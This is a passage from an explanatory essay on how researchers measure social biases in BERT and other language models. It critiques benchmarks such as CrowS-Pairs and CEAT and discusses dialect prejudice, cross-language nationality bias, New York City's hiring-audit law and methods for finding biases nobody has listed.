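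Even on the same test, results can vary with the "seed", which determines the random parameters a network starts training with. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), researchers trained BERT repeatedly with the same recipe and different seeds. They then built pronoun resolvers on each copy and measured the correlation between each resolver's gender preferences for occupations and the real share of women in them. The correlation averaged 0.45, with a spread of 0.11 between copies. If the seed made no difference, the spread would have been 0.05. Two of the copies differed by 0.20, which chance in training the resolvers would rarely produce (p = 0.009).

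The BERT that people download is one such copy. Its makers could have run the same program again and released a model with a noticeably different score. This variation does little to weaken the claim that BERT-style models learn gender stereotypes, since an average of 0.45 is well above zero relative to a spread of 0.11. But it is a serious problem for comparing models in a table like the one above, because each row is a single downloaded model and many of the gaps are modest.

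### Race

May and colleagues found almost no sign of racial bias when they compared vectors for whole sentences in BERT. Tan and Celis suspected that comparing only sentence vectors could miss associations, so they also used the vector for the name or group word within each sentence. They ran 92 association tests, including 31 on race and 34 on gender. In the smaller BERT, 58% of the race tests and 32% of the gender tests were significant. In the larger BERT, the figures were 58% and 12%. They concluded that racial bias is probably more severe than gender bias in such models.

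The shares do not support that comparison very well, because they count how many tests passed a threshold, not how strong the associations were. They also depend on which tests were included. For example, several gender tests check whether men's names are more "pleasant" than women's. Few people hold that stereotype, and Tan and Celis found little sign of it in the models. Adding more such tests would lower the share for gender without any change in BERT.

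Their suspicion about sentence vectors was also only partly right. Across all the context-sensitive models, they found 93 cases in which the sentence vector, the word vector or both gave a significant result. Both did so in only 35 cases, the word vector alone in 34, and the sentence vector alone in 24. An auditor who used only one would have missed many of the associations that the other detected.

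CrowS-Pairs allows a fairer comparison, since its race and gender pairs use the same format. Nangia and colleagues reported these percentages, where 50 means no overall preference for the more stereotyped sentence:

| | Pairs | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 516 | 58.1 | 62.0 | 64.3 |
| Gender | 262 | 58.0 | 57.3 | 64.9 |
| Religion | 105 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 75.2 |
| All nine types | 1,508 | 60.5 | 64.1 | 67.0 |

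A model choosing at random would usually score within about 4 points of 50 on race and within about 6 on gender. BERT's preference is therefore probably real on both, but no stronger on one than on the other.

The pairs themselves are a bigger worry. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four collections of paired sentences, including CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and found that many pairs contain errors or don't make clear what stereotype they are supposed to test. Some of the examples that Nangia and colleagues printed in their own paper have these faults. One pair changes "People from the Middle East smell strongly of perfumes" to "People from the Canada smell strongly of perfume". A model could give the first sentence a higher score merely because it is grammatical. Another pair contrasts "mentally ill people" with "white people", although many people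 are both.

Such faults may not affect both sentences equally. If they did, they would only add noise and pull the scores towards 50. But the second sentence of each pair is an edited copy of the first, with the disadvantaged group swapped out, so it is more likely to sound unnatural. In about 85% of the pairs, the first sentence is also the stereotyped one, so a model with a mild preference for natural English would appear prejudiced.

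The other 15% of the pairs offer a rough check. In these 218 pairs, the sentence written first goes against the stereotype, so a preference for natural English would make a model look less prejudiced. RoBERTa scored 66.3 on the ordinary pairs and 51.4 on these, while BERT scored 61.1 and 56.9. If the two kinds of pairs get equal weight, BERT scores 59.0 and RoBERTa 58.9, so the gap between them in the table almost disappears. ALBERT is still higher, at 65.5. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and the difference between the two kinds of pairs could come from a preference for sentences that mention disadvantaged groups rather than for natural English. Either way, some of RoBERTa's apparent extra bias probably isn't a preference for stereotypes.

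To defend their dataset, CrowS-Pairs, Nangia and colleagues had people check samples from it and from StereoSet. The checkers accepted 80% of the CrowS-Pairs sample and 62% of the StereoSet sample. This supports the claim that CrowS-Pairs is the better of the two, but the checkers still rejected one in five of its sampled pairs.

### Why the evidence on race is thinner

English marks gender in its pronouns, which are among the most common words in any text. An auditor can mask one word, compare "he" with "she", and be fairly sure what the difference means. English has no pronouns for race, and the words "black" and "white" are also colours, so most race tests use first names instead.

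Kurita and colleagues found that only five of the African American names in the standard test are in BERT's vocabulary, so the tokeniser has to assemble the rest from pieces. By contrast, Hossain and colleagues could use BERT with 29 common men's and 29 common women's names, such as Michael and Jennifer.

*Unequal Representations* (Lepori, 2020) tested how much gender information BERT's vectors for names contain. It compared the distances among a set of word vectors with two idealised patterns. In the first, which is correct, women's names sit with female words such as "woman", and men's names sit apart. In the second, men's names sit with the female words instead. BERT's vectors for White names matched the first pattern better (0.37 against 0.02), but its vectors for Black names matched the second better (0.32 against 0.12). Static GloVe vectors matched the correct pattern better for Black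 names, so this information can be learned from text.

If BERT's vector for a Black woman's name does not reliably encode that the name is a woman's, then a test built on such names is a poor way to detect subtler associations. A score near zero may mean only that the vector holds little information about the name. That is also a bias, and perhaps a harmful one, but the test isn't designed to measure it.

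Lepori cites research showing that how "Black" a name seems to people is correlated with factors such as education. An association between a name and unpleasant words could therefore partly reflect class.

Race tests also lack an outside standard. On gender, researchers can compare a model's associations with the share of women in each job. The labour statistics used in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* also list workers by race, but the study used only the gender figures. Most race tests instead measure associations with pleasantness, for which no such statistics exist.

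### Black women and Mexican American women

Lepori avoided the problem with names by using phrases such as "the Black woman". BERT's vectors for Black women were less closely associated with female words than those for White women (0.05 against 0.11), and less closely associated with "Black person" than those for Black men (0.25 against 0.29). The differences are small but statistically reliable. They fit the theory of intersectionality, which holds that people tend to picture a "woman" as White and a "Black person" as a man, so Black women are marginal in both groups.

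Tan and Celis tested whether the disadvantages of gender and race add up. They compared how closely names were associated with pleasant and unpleasant words, using White men's names as the reference. With the smaller BERT's sentence vectors, the effect was 0.14 for White women, 0.94 for Black men and 1.48 for Black women, as we would expect if the disadvantages accumulate. But with the vectors of the names themselves, the effects were −0.59, 0.85 and 0.42, so the bias was smaller against Black women than against Black men.

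Their results for the stereotype of the angry Black woman are even less stable. In the larger BERT, the effect, which can be at most 2, was 1.69 when the input was a name alone, 0.08 when measured on the same names inside a simple sentence, and 0.00 when measured on the whole sentence.

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, reply to this kind of problem by giving up on finding the right sentence. A context-sensitive model has no single bias for a word, they argue, but a whole distribution of biases across contexts, and a template picks out one point in it. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) estimates the distribution:

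1. For every word in the test, collect sentences containing it from comments posted on Reddit in 2014.
2. Pick one sentence at random for each word and compute the word's vector in that sentence.
3. Calculate the usual association test's effect size from these vectors.
4. Repeat 10,000 times.
5. Combine the 10,000 effect sizes into a weighted average, giving less weight to the noisier ones. The formula comes from medical and psychological research, where it combines separate studies that are not expected to agree exactly.

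They ran the test once with freshly drawn sentences and once with a fixed set of sentences, the same for every model. For BERT, the combined effects included these:

| Association | Random sentences | Fixed sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Men's/women's names, career/family | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Male/female terms, science/arts | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| White/Black names, pleasant/unpleasant (three versions) | 0.44, 0.47, 0.02 | 0.31, 0.49, 0.07 |
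| Black women/White men, stereotypes of each | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Mexican American women/White men, stereotypes of each | 0.68 | 0.51 |

Guo and Caliskan conclude that biases against women from minority groups are the strongest of all. But their tests of these biases use stereotypes from an earlier survey of people and compare two groups that differ in both race and gender. Large effects are therefore unsurprising and can't be compared directly with those from a test on gender alone. The conclusion also doesn't hold consistently in BERT, where the link between gender and career is stronger than any of the intersectional effects when the tests use random sentences.

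The table also shows that CEAT reduces the problem of choosing sentences but doesn't remove it, because the effect for gender and career more than halves from one column to the other. The p-values are of little use here, because repeating the draw 10,000 times makes almost any average "significant". One of the race effects is 0.02, far too small to matter, but its p-value is below one in ten million. More draws also don't add any names to the test, and the limited list of names is a large part of the uncertainty.

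ELMo, an older model with a different kind of network, ranks as the most biased on CEAT, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. But Tan and Celis had found that only 8% of their tests on ELMo were significant, the lowest share of any model. They suspected that ELMo lost the associations because it builds unfamiliar names from characters. Both teams started from the same association test, so the disagreement must come from the sentences, the word lists or the way they extracted the vectors.

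Guo and Caliskan suggest that the ranking reflects how strongly each model adapts a word's vector to its context. The more a model does this, the more its bias varies and the lower its average bias. Their control tests suggest another explanation for GPT-2's low scores. Practically everyone finds musical instruments more pleasant than weapons, and BERT's effect for this was 0.94 with random sentences. GPT-2's was −0.27, which would mean that it associates weapons with pleasantness. More likely, the test doesn't work on GPT-2's vectors, in which case its low scores on race and gender can't be used to judge how biased it is.

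### Nationality in six languages

The race tests above use American categories and mostly American names. *Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT* (Ahn and Oh, 2021) covers nationality instead, in separate BERT models for English, German, Spanish, Korean, Turkish and Chinese. Ahn and Oh masked the country in sentences such as "A person from ____ is an enemy", divided each country's probability by its prior, and rescaled the results for 30 countries to add up to one. With no bias, each country would get about 0.03.

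The English model gave America 0.09, Iraq 0.08 and Syria 0.07. The Korean model gave Japan 0.31, more than nine times an even share. The Turkish model ranked China highest, and the Chinese model ranked Turkey highest. Ahn and Oh connect these results with history, such as Japan's occupation of Korea. That explanation is plausible for Japan, but they didn't trace any of the associations to the training text. It is also easy to find an explanation after seeing the result. For example, America might rank first in English because Americans write a lot about enemies of America.

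Ahn and Oh scored each model by how much its corrected log probabilities vary between countries, averaged over ten templates and 70 attributes such as occupations and "refugee". The English model scored 0.81, the German 5.84, the Korean 15.29 and the Chinese 65.41. A multilingual BERT scored 0.66 in English but 208 in Chinese and 393 in Korean.

The largest numbers probably do not measure prejudice. A variance of 393 in log probability means that a country's probability typically differs from the average by a factor of several hundred million, which is more extreme than any pattern in how people write about foreigners. A more likely cause is that the method multiplies the probabilities of all the pieces of a country's name, so names that the tokeniser splits get tiny probabilities that vary widely between sentences. Ahn and Oh attribute the Korean and Turkish results to the multilingual model's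 weakness in languages with less training text. Further training on Chinese text cut the Chinese score from 208 to 22, which also suggests that much of that score came from poor knowledge of the language. The summary scores are therefore poor evidence that the Chinese model is eighty times as biased as the English one, though the examples about enemies are good evidence that associations differ between languages.

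### Do the scores predict harm?

What BERT puts in a blank matters mainly if it affects the products built from it. Kurita and colleagues report a correlation of 0.207 between their score and the bias of their pronoun resolver, though their introduction calls the two "highly correlated". A correlation of that size accounts for only about 4% of the variation, so the score is of little help in predicting what the resolver will do with a given passage.

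Later work made the link look weaker still. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2021) compared association tests on word vectors with the behaviour of systems that used those vectors to resolve pronouns or detect hate speech, and found no reliable correlation. The vectors were static, so the result may not hold for BERT.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) altered the bias in a pre-trained RoBERTa model, then fine-tuned the model to classify occupations from biographies and to detect toxic comments. Reducing the bias before fine-tuning did little to make the finished classifiers fairer. Bias in the fine-tuning data better explained the classifiers' behaviour. Pre-training still mattered somewhat, because simply rebalancing the fine-tuning data did not solve the problem either.

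Hossain and colleagues trained BERT further on about 6,500 news sentences, half of them copies with the genders swapped, and its "he/she" score fell from 1.27 to 0.08. They chose sentences containing the same pronouns and the same 60 occupations as the test, so the model was trained on material similar to what it was tested on. Its accuracy at judging sentiment stayed at about 92%, so the extra training did not harm it on that task. They did not test whether a tool built on the new model would treat men and women more equally, and Steed and colleagues' results suggest we shouldn't assume that it would.

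A more dependable approach is to test the finished tool. Ahn and Oh did this with a BERT classifier for toxic comments. They counted how often it flagged harmless comments that mentioned particular countries:

| Country mentioned | Toxic comments in training data | Harmless comments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 6.5% | 12.9% |
| Iraq | 4.2% | 10.3% |
| Iran | 8.1% | 8.4% |
| France | 2.1% | 3.0% |
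| Ireland | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Italy | 2.0% | 1.7% |

The classifier is about seven times as likely to flag a harmless comment about Afghanistan as one about Italy. We can see that this is a problem without using templates or word vectors. The fine-tuning data probably explain much of it, as Steed and colleagues would predict, because more of the training comments about Afghanistan, Iraq and Iran were toxic. But the data don't explain all of it, since comments about Iran were toxic nearly twice as often as comments about Iraq, yet the classifier wrongly flagged comments about Iraq more often. The rest could come from what BERT learned before fine-tuning, or from chance if only a few test comments mentioned each country.

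## Why no list of biases is complete

Ahn and Oh chose to test countries, and so discovered that their classifier wrongly flags comments about Afghanistan. An auditor who tested only gender and race would have missed this. Adding nationality, age, religion, disability and other attributes to the list helps, but nobody can finish it. Attributes combine into more groups than anyone can test, and the categories themselves differ between societies. Models also react to signs of a group that no one has named, and some of their biases have nothing to do with social groups.

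### Combinations

Suppose an auditor lists ten attributes, such as gender, age and religion, and gives each of them four values. The number of groups defined by m attributes is the number of ways to choose m of the ten, multiplied by 4 to the power m. The last column below shows how many tests would come out positive by chance at the usual 5% level if the model had no bias.

| Attributes combined | Ways to choose them | Groups | Expected false alarms |
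|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| 2 | 45 | 720 | 36 |
| 3 | 120 | 7,680 | 384 |
| 4 | 210 | 53,760 | 2,688 |

Someone who wanted to test every group defined by all ten attributes would have more than a million of them.

These figures assume one test per group. If the auditor measures how strongly the model links each group defined by three attributes with each of 60 occupations, there are 460,800 tests and about 23,000 false alarms. A multiple-testing correction would remove nearly all of the false alarms by requiring stronger evidence for every group, but such evidence is rarely available for small groups.

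A hiring tool might process 100,000 applicants and select 40% of them. If three unrelated attributes each describe 5% of applicants, only 12 or 13 people would have all three. If the tool treated them equally, we would expect it to select about five, and anything from two to eight would be unremarkable. If it halved their chances, it would select two or three, which is still within that range. Even a severe bias would therefore usually go unnoticed in a group this small, before any correction for the other 7,679 tests.

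Template tests may not avoid this problem, even though an auditor can write as many sentences as needed about, say, elderly deaf Sikh women. People seldom write such phrases, so the model will have seen few of them in training. An odd score might reflect a stereotype or merely an unfamiliar string of adjectives.

Auditors can't reliably test just the 40 single groups and calculate the biases for combinations of them, because biases don't always add up. Tan and Celis's results for Black women added up with one kind of BERT vector but not with another.

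### Place and time

Caste is not among the nine American categories in CrowS-Pairs, though an auditor in India would put it near the top of the list. Adding the category would not be enough, because Indian surnames often indicate caste to people who know the system, but an American auditor could read the same model output without noticing what the names indicate.

Névéol, Dupont and colleagues (2022) adapted the CrowS-Pairs dataset to France in *French CrowS-Pairs*. They translated 1,467 of the American sentence pairs and collected 212 new ones from French speakers. While translating, they also had to identify which stereotypes were specific to American culture. Four BERT-style models, three French and one multilingual, assigned higher probability to the stereotyped sentences in most categories.

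The translated pairs let auditors compare France with the United States, but they test French models mainly for biases that Americans thought of. About one pair in eight is new. That share depends on how many sentences the volunteers contributed, so it doesn't measure how much French prejudice the American list missed. A list from another country can miss strong associations. Ahn and Oh's Korean model, for example, linked Japan with enemies, an association an American auditor would hardly have thought to test.

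Lists of biases also go out of date. In *Detecting Subtle Biases*, Bali, Farsi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models judge people by their attitude to AI. They believe that nobody had studied this attribute systematically before, and few auditors would have thought of it when BERT came out. Stereotypes about familiar groups change too. In a series of studies that began in 1933, psychologists asked Americans to choose adjectives that best described various ethnic groups. The adjectives chosen for African Americans became more favourable from one study to the next. A test built on current stereotypes could therefore miss older ones that a model had learned from older text.

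### Groups that nobody names

Most of the race tests described so far tell the model the group, with a word such as "Black" or a typical first name. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) asked what models infer about a person from a sample of their writing when dialect is the only sign of race.

The dialect was African American English, which many Black Americans speak and which has its own grammar. For example, "be" can mark something that happens habitually. The comparison was with standardised American English. Sociolinguists have long studied attitudes to dialects with the matched guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues did the same with text:

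1. Take a tweet in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream".
2. Take a version in standardised English, "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream".
3. Put each into a prompt such as "a person who says ____ tends to be", and read off the probability of an adjective such as "lazy" as the next word.
4. Take the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second.
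5. Average over all the pairs of tweets, and repeat with other prompts.

A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with African American English. The score doesn't need Kurita's correction for the prior, because it compares the same adjective in the same position. If "lazy" is a common word, that raises both probabilities alike.

They used 2,019 tweets with translations, plus a second collection of 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect. The pairs isolate the effect of grammar and vocabulary. The unpaired tweets are more like what a screening tool would receive, since speakers of different dialects also tend to write about different things. The two collections gave similar results.

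The study covered 12 models from five families. Two were versions of RoBERTa, and the rest generate text. The adjectives came from the psychologists' studies, so the models could be compared with Americans of different periods. The five adjectives that RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 associated most with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five that people chose for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. Across the models, agreement with people was highest for the 1933 study and fell with each later one. The models' top adjectives were more negative than those people chose in any of the studies.

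Hofmann and colleagues repeated the test with the words "Black" and "White" in place of the tweets. This time RoBERTa's top adjectives for Black people were more positive than in any of the human studies. An auditor who used only this second test would have concluded that RoBERTa had no racial prejudice, or even favored Black people. The size of the contrast depends on the test, since CrowS-Pairs also names the groups and found that RoBERTa tended to prefer racial stereotypes.

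They also tested three kinds of decision:

- **Jobs.** On average, the 84 occupations were slightly less probable after African American English, by between 4 and 5%. More important is which jobs suffered. Those least associated with the dialect, such as professor and economist, need a degree, while those most associated with it included cook and guard. The association accounted for about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.
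- **Verdicts.** The models had to choose between "acquitted" and "convicted" for a person accused of an unspecified crime, with a tweet as the only evidence. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standardised English.
- **Sentences.** Told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standardised English.

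In the courtroom experiment, a model that convicts more than 60% of defendants because of a tweet about bad dreams is not weighing evidence, and no court works this way. Hofmann and colleagues call the tasks constructed and say they don't support using models for such decisions. The experiment does show that dialect alone shifts the choice, and against the same people each time. The difference in convictions appeared in every model family they could test, including RoBERTa.

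Hofmann and colleagues ran the same test on Appalachian English and on text with random errors, and found that a bias against informal or non-standard writing in general did not adequately explain the results. They also tested features of African American English one at a time, such as "finna" for something about to happen, or leaving out "is". Each evoked the stereotypes on its own, some much more strongly than others. The models may still be reacting partly to class or education, which people also infer from dialect, but the distinction makes little difference to an applicant whom a screening tool rejects.

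The result applies to RoBERTa, which was trained on a large amount of web text. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, which probably contain much less of this dialect and less mockery of it, so BERT may behave differently.

Race is on every list of biases, but here the list of signs by which a model can recognise race was incomplete. Completing that list would mean adding grammatical features, surnames, neighbourhoods, schools, hobbies and anything else that differs between groups. A fix can also work for one sign and not another. GPT-3.5's makers trained it on people's ratings of its answers, which they had not done with its predecessor, GPT-3. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-3.5's explicit stereotypes about Black people were much more favourable than GPT-3's (1.05 against 0.22), but its stereotypes about speakers of the dialect hardly differed (−1.03 against −1.15, a gap that chance could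 easily produce).

### Biases about no group

Bohannon's sentiment tool reacted to a politician's name, which isn't on any list of protected groups. A model can also react to the length of a text, its punctuation or a particular phrase. A résumé screener might favour people who write dates in one format. Societies classify people by a limited number of categories, but a network can use any of an unlimited number of features in a text.

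Many of these biases harm nobody in particular and only make the tool worse, but it is hard to tell in advance which ones are harmless. An auditor who didn't recognise the verb forms in the dialect results as African American English would have seen a quirk of grammar rather than a racial bias.

### Longer lists

Several teams have tried to make lists longer and involve more people in writing them. Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) built *HolisticBias* from nearly 600 terms that describe people, covering 13 attributes such as ability, body type and religion. They worked with experts and members of the groups concerned, who suggested terms and corrected ones that outsiders get wrong. Combined with sentence templates, the terms produce more than 450,000 prompts.

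Felkner, Chang and colleagues (2023) built *WinoQueer* from a survey of LGBTQ+ people rather than from a word list. They asked which harmful stereotypes respondents had encountered and turned the answers into more than 45,000 sentence pairs. The pairs follow the format of CrowS-Pairs, which already has a category for sexual orientation. The survey added stereotypes about particular identities, such as bisexual or transgender people, that a single category tends to group together.

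*SHADES* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) contains over 300 stereotypes from 37 regions in 16 languages, and records where people recognise each one. This improves on translating an American list, but the sample is small. If no two regions shared a stereotype, there would be about eight for each region.

Bali and colleagues added five attributes they considered neglected: residency status, political ideology, fitness, education and attitude to AI. They divided these into 16 groups, such as immigrants, socialists and AI sceptics. They wrote ethical scenarios by hand, had GPT-4o turn each into an unethical counterpart, and added 150 neutral ones, such as a person eating lunch. This gave them 1,016 scenarios. They then asked 12 text-generating models from OpenAI, Google and Meta how likely a member of each group was to act as each scenario described, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very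 high". A group's score is the average likelihood of the ethical acts minus that of the unethical ones. They found biases on all five attributes, and the strongest were in Meta's Llama models.

The result is less surprising given that the prompt requires a separate judgement of each group. To answer, a model has to predict how immigrants differ from citizens, and any consistent prediction counts as a bias. The result doesn't show that the model would treat an immigrant differently when nobody asked it to compare the two groups.

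In public red-teaming, organisers invite people to make a system misbehave and report what they find. In late 2024, Singapore's government and the non-profit Humane Intelligence had participants from nine Asian countries look for cultural bias in four language models. The participants worked in English and in their own languages, so they could recognise biases that an English-speaking auditor would not have understood. The method suits chatbots better than encoders such as BERT, because anybody can talk to a chatbot, but to red-team BERT the organisers would first need a tool built on it, such as a toxicity filter.

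Most of the biases these projects added to the tests were already familiar to someone. The people who answered the *WinoQueer* survey knew the stereotypes from experience, and the speakers who contributed to *SHADES* had grown up with theirs. The biases were missing from earlier tests because nobody had asked the people who knew them. Asking them is worthwhile, perhaps more so than finding a curious new bias, but it is different from finding a bias that nobody suspects.

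*HolisticBias* came closer to finding biases nobody had listed. Smith and colleagues chose the groups in advance, but they let the chatbots reply freely and then compared the replies. Some chatbots responded with pity to people who had merely mentioned a disability, which gave the paper its title, *"I'm sorry to hear that"*. *WinoQueer* and CrowS-Pairs fix both the group and the stereotype, so they only measure how a model scores on stereotypes already listed. Red-teaming is the most open-ended of these methods because participants can try anything, but its findings still depend on what they think to try and what strikes them as wrong.

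### A legal audit built on a list

New York City's Local Law 144 gives a list of biases legal force. It applies to employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it took effect in July 2023 and was the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers must have an independent auditor examine the tool within the year before they use it.

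The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, takes the groups from the categories that employers already report to the federal government. The auditor must calculate ratios for two sexes, seven categories of race and ethnicity, and the 14 combinations of the two.

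The law includes the combinations, which many academic tests do not. But it omits age and disability, though other laws ban discrimination on both. *Null Compliance* avoids the law's term, "bias audit", because the audits measure only one type of bias against a narrow set of groups. DCWP also told auditors in a presentation that they may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically defensible because ratios for a handful of people are mostly noise, but it means the smallest groups, often the intersectional ones, can be missing from the audit.

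Unlike a template test, this kind of audit counts what happens to real applicants, so it can detect a bias even when the auditor doesn't know what triggered it. If a tool marked down African American English, the selection rate for Black applicants would fall, even if the auditor had never heard of the dialect. But the fall might be too small to notice. Suppose the tool selects 40% of applicants in general, and halves the chances of the one Black applicant in ten whose writing shows the dialect. The rate for Black applicants as a whole falls to 38%, which is 0.95 times the general rate. American regulators traditionally become concerned when that ratio is below 0.8.

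Biases can also cancel out. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of hiring tools that pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. For example, a tool could select 60% of Black applicants and 40% of White applicants for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for management jobs. If equal numbers from each group apply for each job and the auditor pools the two jobs, both groups have a selection rate of 50%, and the ratio between the rates is a perfect 1. The auditor could detect the problem by separating the jobs, but that adds another attribute to the list and leaves less data for each group.

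The New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law was "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law also doesn't require employers to act on a bad result. But JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that New York State's anti-discrimination law now covers practices that put a group at a disadvantage, even unintentionally. An employer who publishes a poor ratio and keeps using the tool may therefore be giving rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim.

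The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires the city to study how algorithmic tools affect employees. In November, the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that DCWP had gained money, staff and a new analytics division under a more aggressive commissioner. It advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement would make more employers carry out the audits, but it would not add any groups to the list.

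### The case for a fixed list

Auditors should still use lists, even though none is complete. Without a common list, researchers could not have compared BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on the same 1,508 pairs, and nobody could tell whether next year's model is better than this year's. A regulator also has to tell employers beforehand what they must measure, because companies cannot follow an instruction to "look for anything unusual" and courts cannot enforce it.

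Naming a bias in advance also has a statistical advantage. An auditor who does so and tests it once can take a p-value of 0.01 roughly at face value. The same p-value is weak evidence if it is the most striking of 7,680 results, since chance alone would produce about 77 that low or lower.

The most important argument is that finding a difference in a model's behaviour doesn't show whether the difference is harmful. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that their reasons for studying bias were often vague or inconsistent, and that many did not explain why the behaviour they measured was harmful. It urged researchers to state which behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. An open search can't answer these questions. It may report that a model treats texts with semicolons differently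 and that it treats texts about deaf people differently, without indicating that the second matters more. Gender and race are on the lists because people have suffered on account of them.

This is a good reason to start from a list, but a list doesn't guarantee that anyone has thought about harm. Most of the papers that Blodgett and colleagues criticised were about familiar biases such as gender. Their argument applies after a search as well as before it. People could search for differences first and then ask whom each one would hurt, as long as the search finds few enough to consider properly.

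### Searching without naming the bias

Kruspe (2024), in *Towards detecting unanticipated bias in Large Language Models*, argues for searching for biases that nobody has listed. In the main example, GPT-4 wrote a story about the careers of a tall friend and a short one, and linked their height to their jobs in a way that could affect recruitment. Kruspe argues that asking the model directly for stereotypes about tall people would not have revealed this. The purpose of test questions is also often obvious. When Kruspe gave ChatGPT items from StereoSet, it immediately recognised that they were about bias.

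Kruspe proposes two ways to look for biases without naming them in advance, both of which need only the model's inputs and outputs. One uses the model's uncertainty. Kruspe reasons that a bias comes from only part of the training text and that other text contradicts it, so a biased answer should be less stable than a sound one. An auditor could reword the question, repeat it, put it to several models or ask the model how confident it is, then look more closely at answers that vary a lot.

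In the other approach, the auditor deletes or replaces words in an input one at a time to see which changes alter the output. With a sentiment tool, this could reveal an unexpected dependence on a name such as "Trump" even if nobody had listed politicians. Some biases appear only when several features occur together, so Kruspe also suggests training a simpler model to imitate the original on many altered inputs. The simpler model could then show which combinations matter.

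Kruspe's paper contains no experiments on either approach, and there are reasons to doubt the uncertainty-based one. It assumes that models with different designs and training data are unlikely to share a bias. Yet Hofmann and colleagues found the same prejudice against a dialect in all five model families they tested, and every encoder that Hossain and colleagues measured had a gender preference. If an auditor tested all of these models for such a bias, their answers would largely agree, and the method would count that agreement as evidence against bias. Kruspe acknowledges that the method could miss a bias that is strongly overrepresented in the training data. Such biases are likely to be the most widespread, so the method may work best on rare ones. Uncertainty also has causes other than bias, such as a question that is too hard.

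Altering the input looks more promising because it tests what the output depends on, whether or not the model is confident. But it still examines one text at a time, so somebody has to choose the texts. It also shows only that a word affects the output, not whether it should. A patient's sex, for example, is essential to some diagnoses and irrelevant to others. Kruspe accepts that a person must make this judgment, and that people may overlook a bias they share.

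Measuring how well such a search works is also hard, because no one has a list of the unanticipated biases it should find. Kruspe suggests testing the method on a planted bias. A researcher would give a model hidden instructions to behave in a biased way, for example by playing a prejudiced character, and then check whether the method finds the bias without seeing the instructions. Success would be informative, but a planted bias may be easier to find than one a model learned from its training text.

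## Finding biases by clustering word vectors

Kruspe's proposals for searching without a list still require somebody to choose the texts. Static word vectors avoid this because each word has a single vector, so software can compare every frequent word with every name. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) built an algorithm on this idea and called the task Unsupervised Bias Enumeration. An auditor gives the algorithm a set of word vectors and a list of first names, without labeling the names by gender, race or any other group. The algorithm then generates and runs its own WEAT-style association tests.

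### An algorithm that writes its own tests

The algorithm relies on two regularities in word vectors. Words that occur in similar contexts, including names, form clusters. Analogous pairs of words also tend to differ in the same direction, so the step from "John" to "Mary" is nearly parallel to the step from "king" to "queen". If the step from one group of names to another is parallel to the step from one set of jobs to another, the vectors associate each group of names with the corresponding set of jobs.

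With the default settings, the search takes seven steps:

1. **Clean the names.** "May" and "Virginia" are first names, but their vectors mostly reflect the month and the state. A simple classifier learns to tell names from other words, and the algorithm drops the 20% of names that look least like names.
2. **Group the names.** A standard method called k-means sorts them into 12 groups. It assigns each name to the nearest of 12 centres, moves each centre to the average of its names, and repeats until the groups settle.
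3. **Group the words.** The same method sorts the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 topics, such as food or occupations.
4. **Divide up each topic.** Each word in a topic goes to the name group whose average vector is nearest.
5. **Keep three words.** For each name group and topic, the algorithm keeps the three words with the strongest association.
6. **Test the result** against 10,000 random rotations.
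7. **Correct for the number of tests** with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

The score for the association compares a name group with the other groups, and its three words with the rest of their topic:

score = (X − μ) · (A − T)

Here X is the average vector of the names in the group, μ is the average over all the groups, A is the average vector of the three words, and T is the average vector of all the words in the topic. The algorithm first scales every vector to length 1. The dot means multiplying the two differences coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Subtracting μ removes what all the names have in common, and subtracting T does the same for the food words.

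This invented example has two dimensions, two name groups and four food words. The first group's average is (1, 0) and the second's is (0, 1), so μ is (0.5, 0.5). The average of the four words, T, is (0.66, 0.66). The algorithm selects one word per group here, instead of three, to keep the example short.

| Word | Vector | Nearest group | Score with that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| tortilla | (0.96, 0.28) | first | 0.34 |
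| rice | (0.80, 0.60) | first | 0.10 |
| soup | (0.60, 0.80) | second | 0.10 |
| bagel | (0.28, 0.96) | second | 0.34 |

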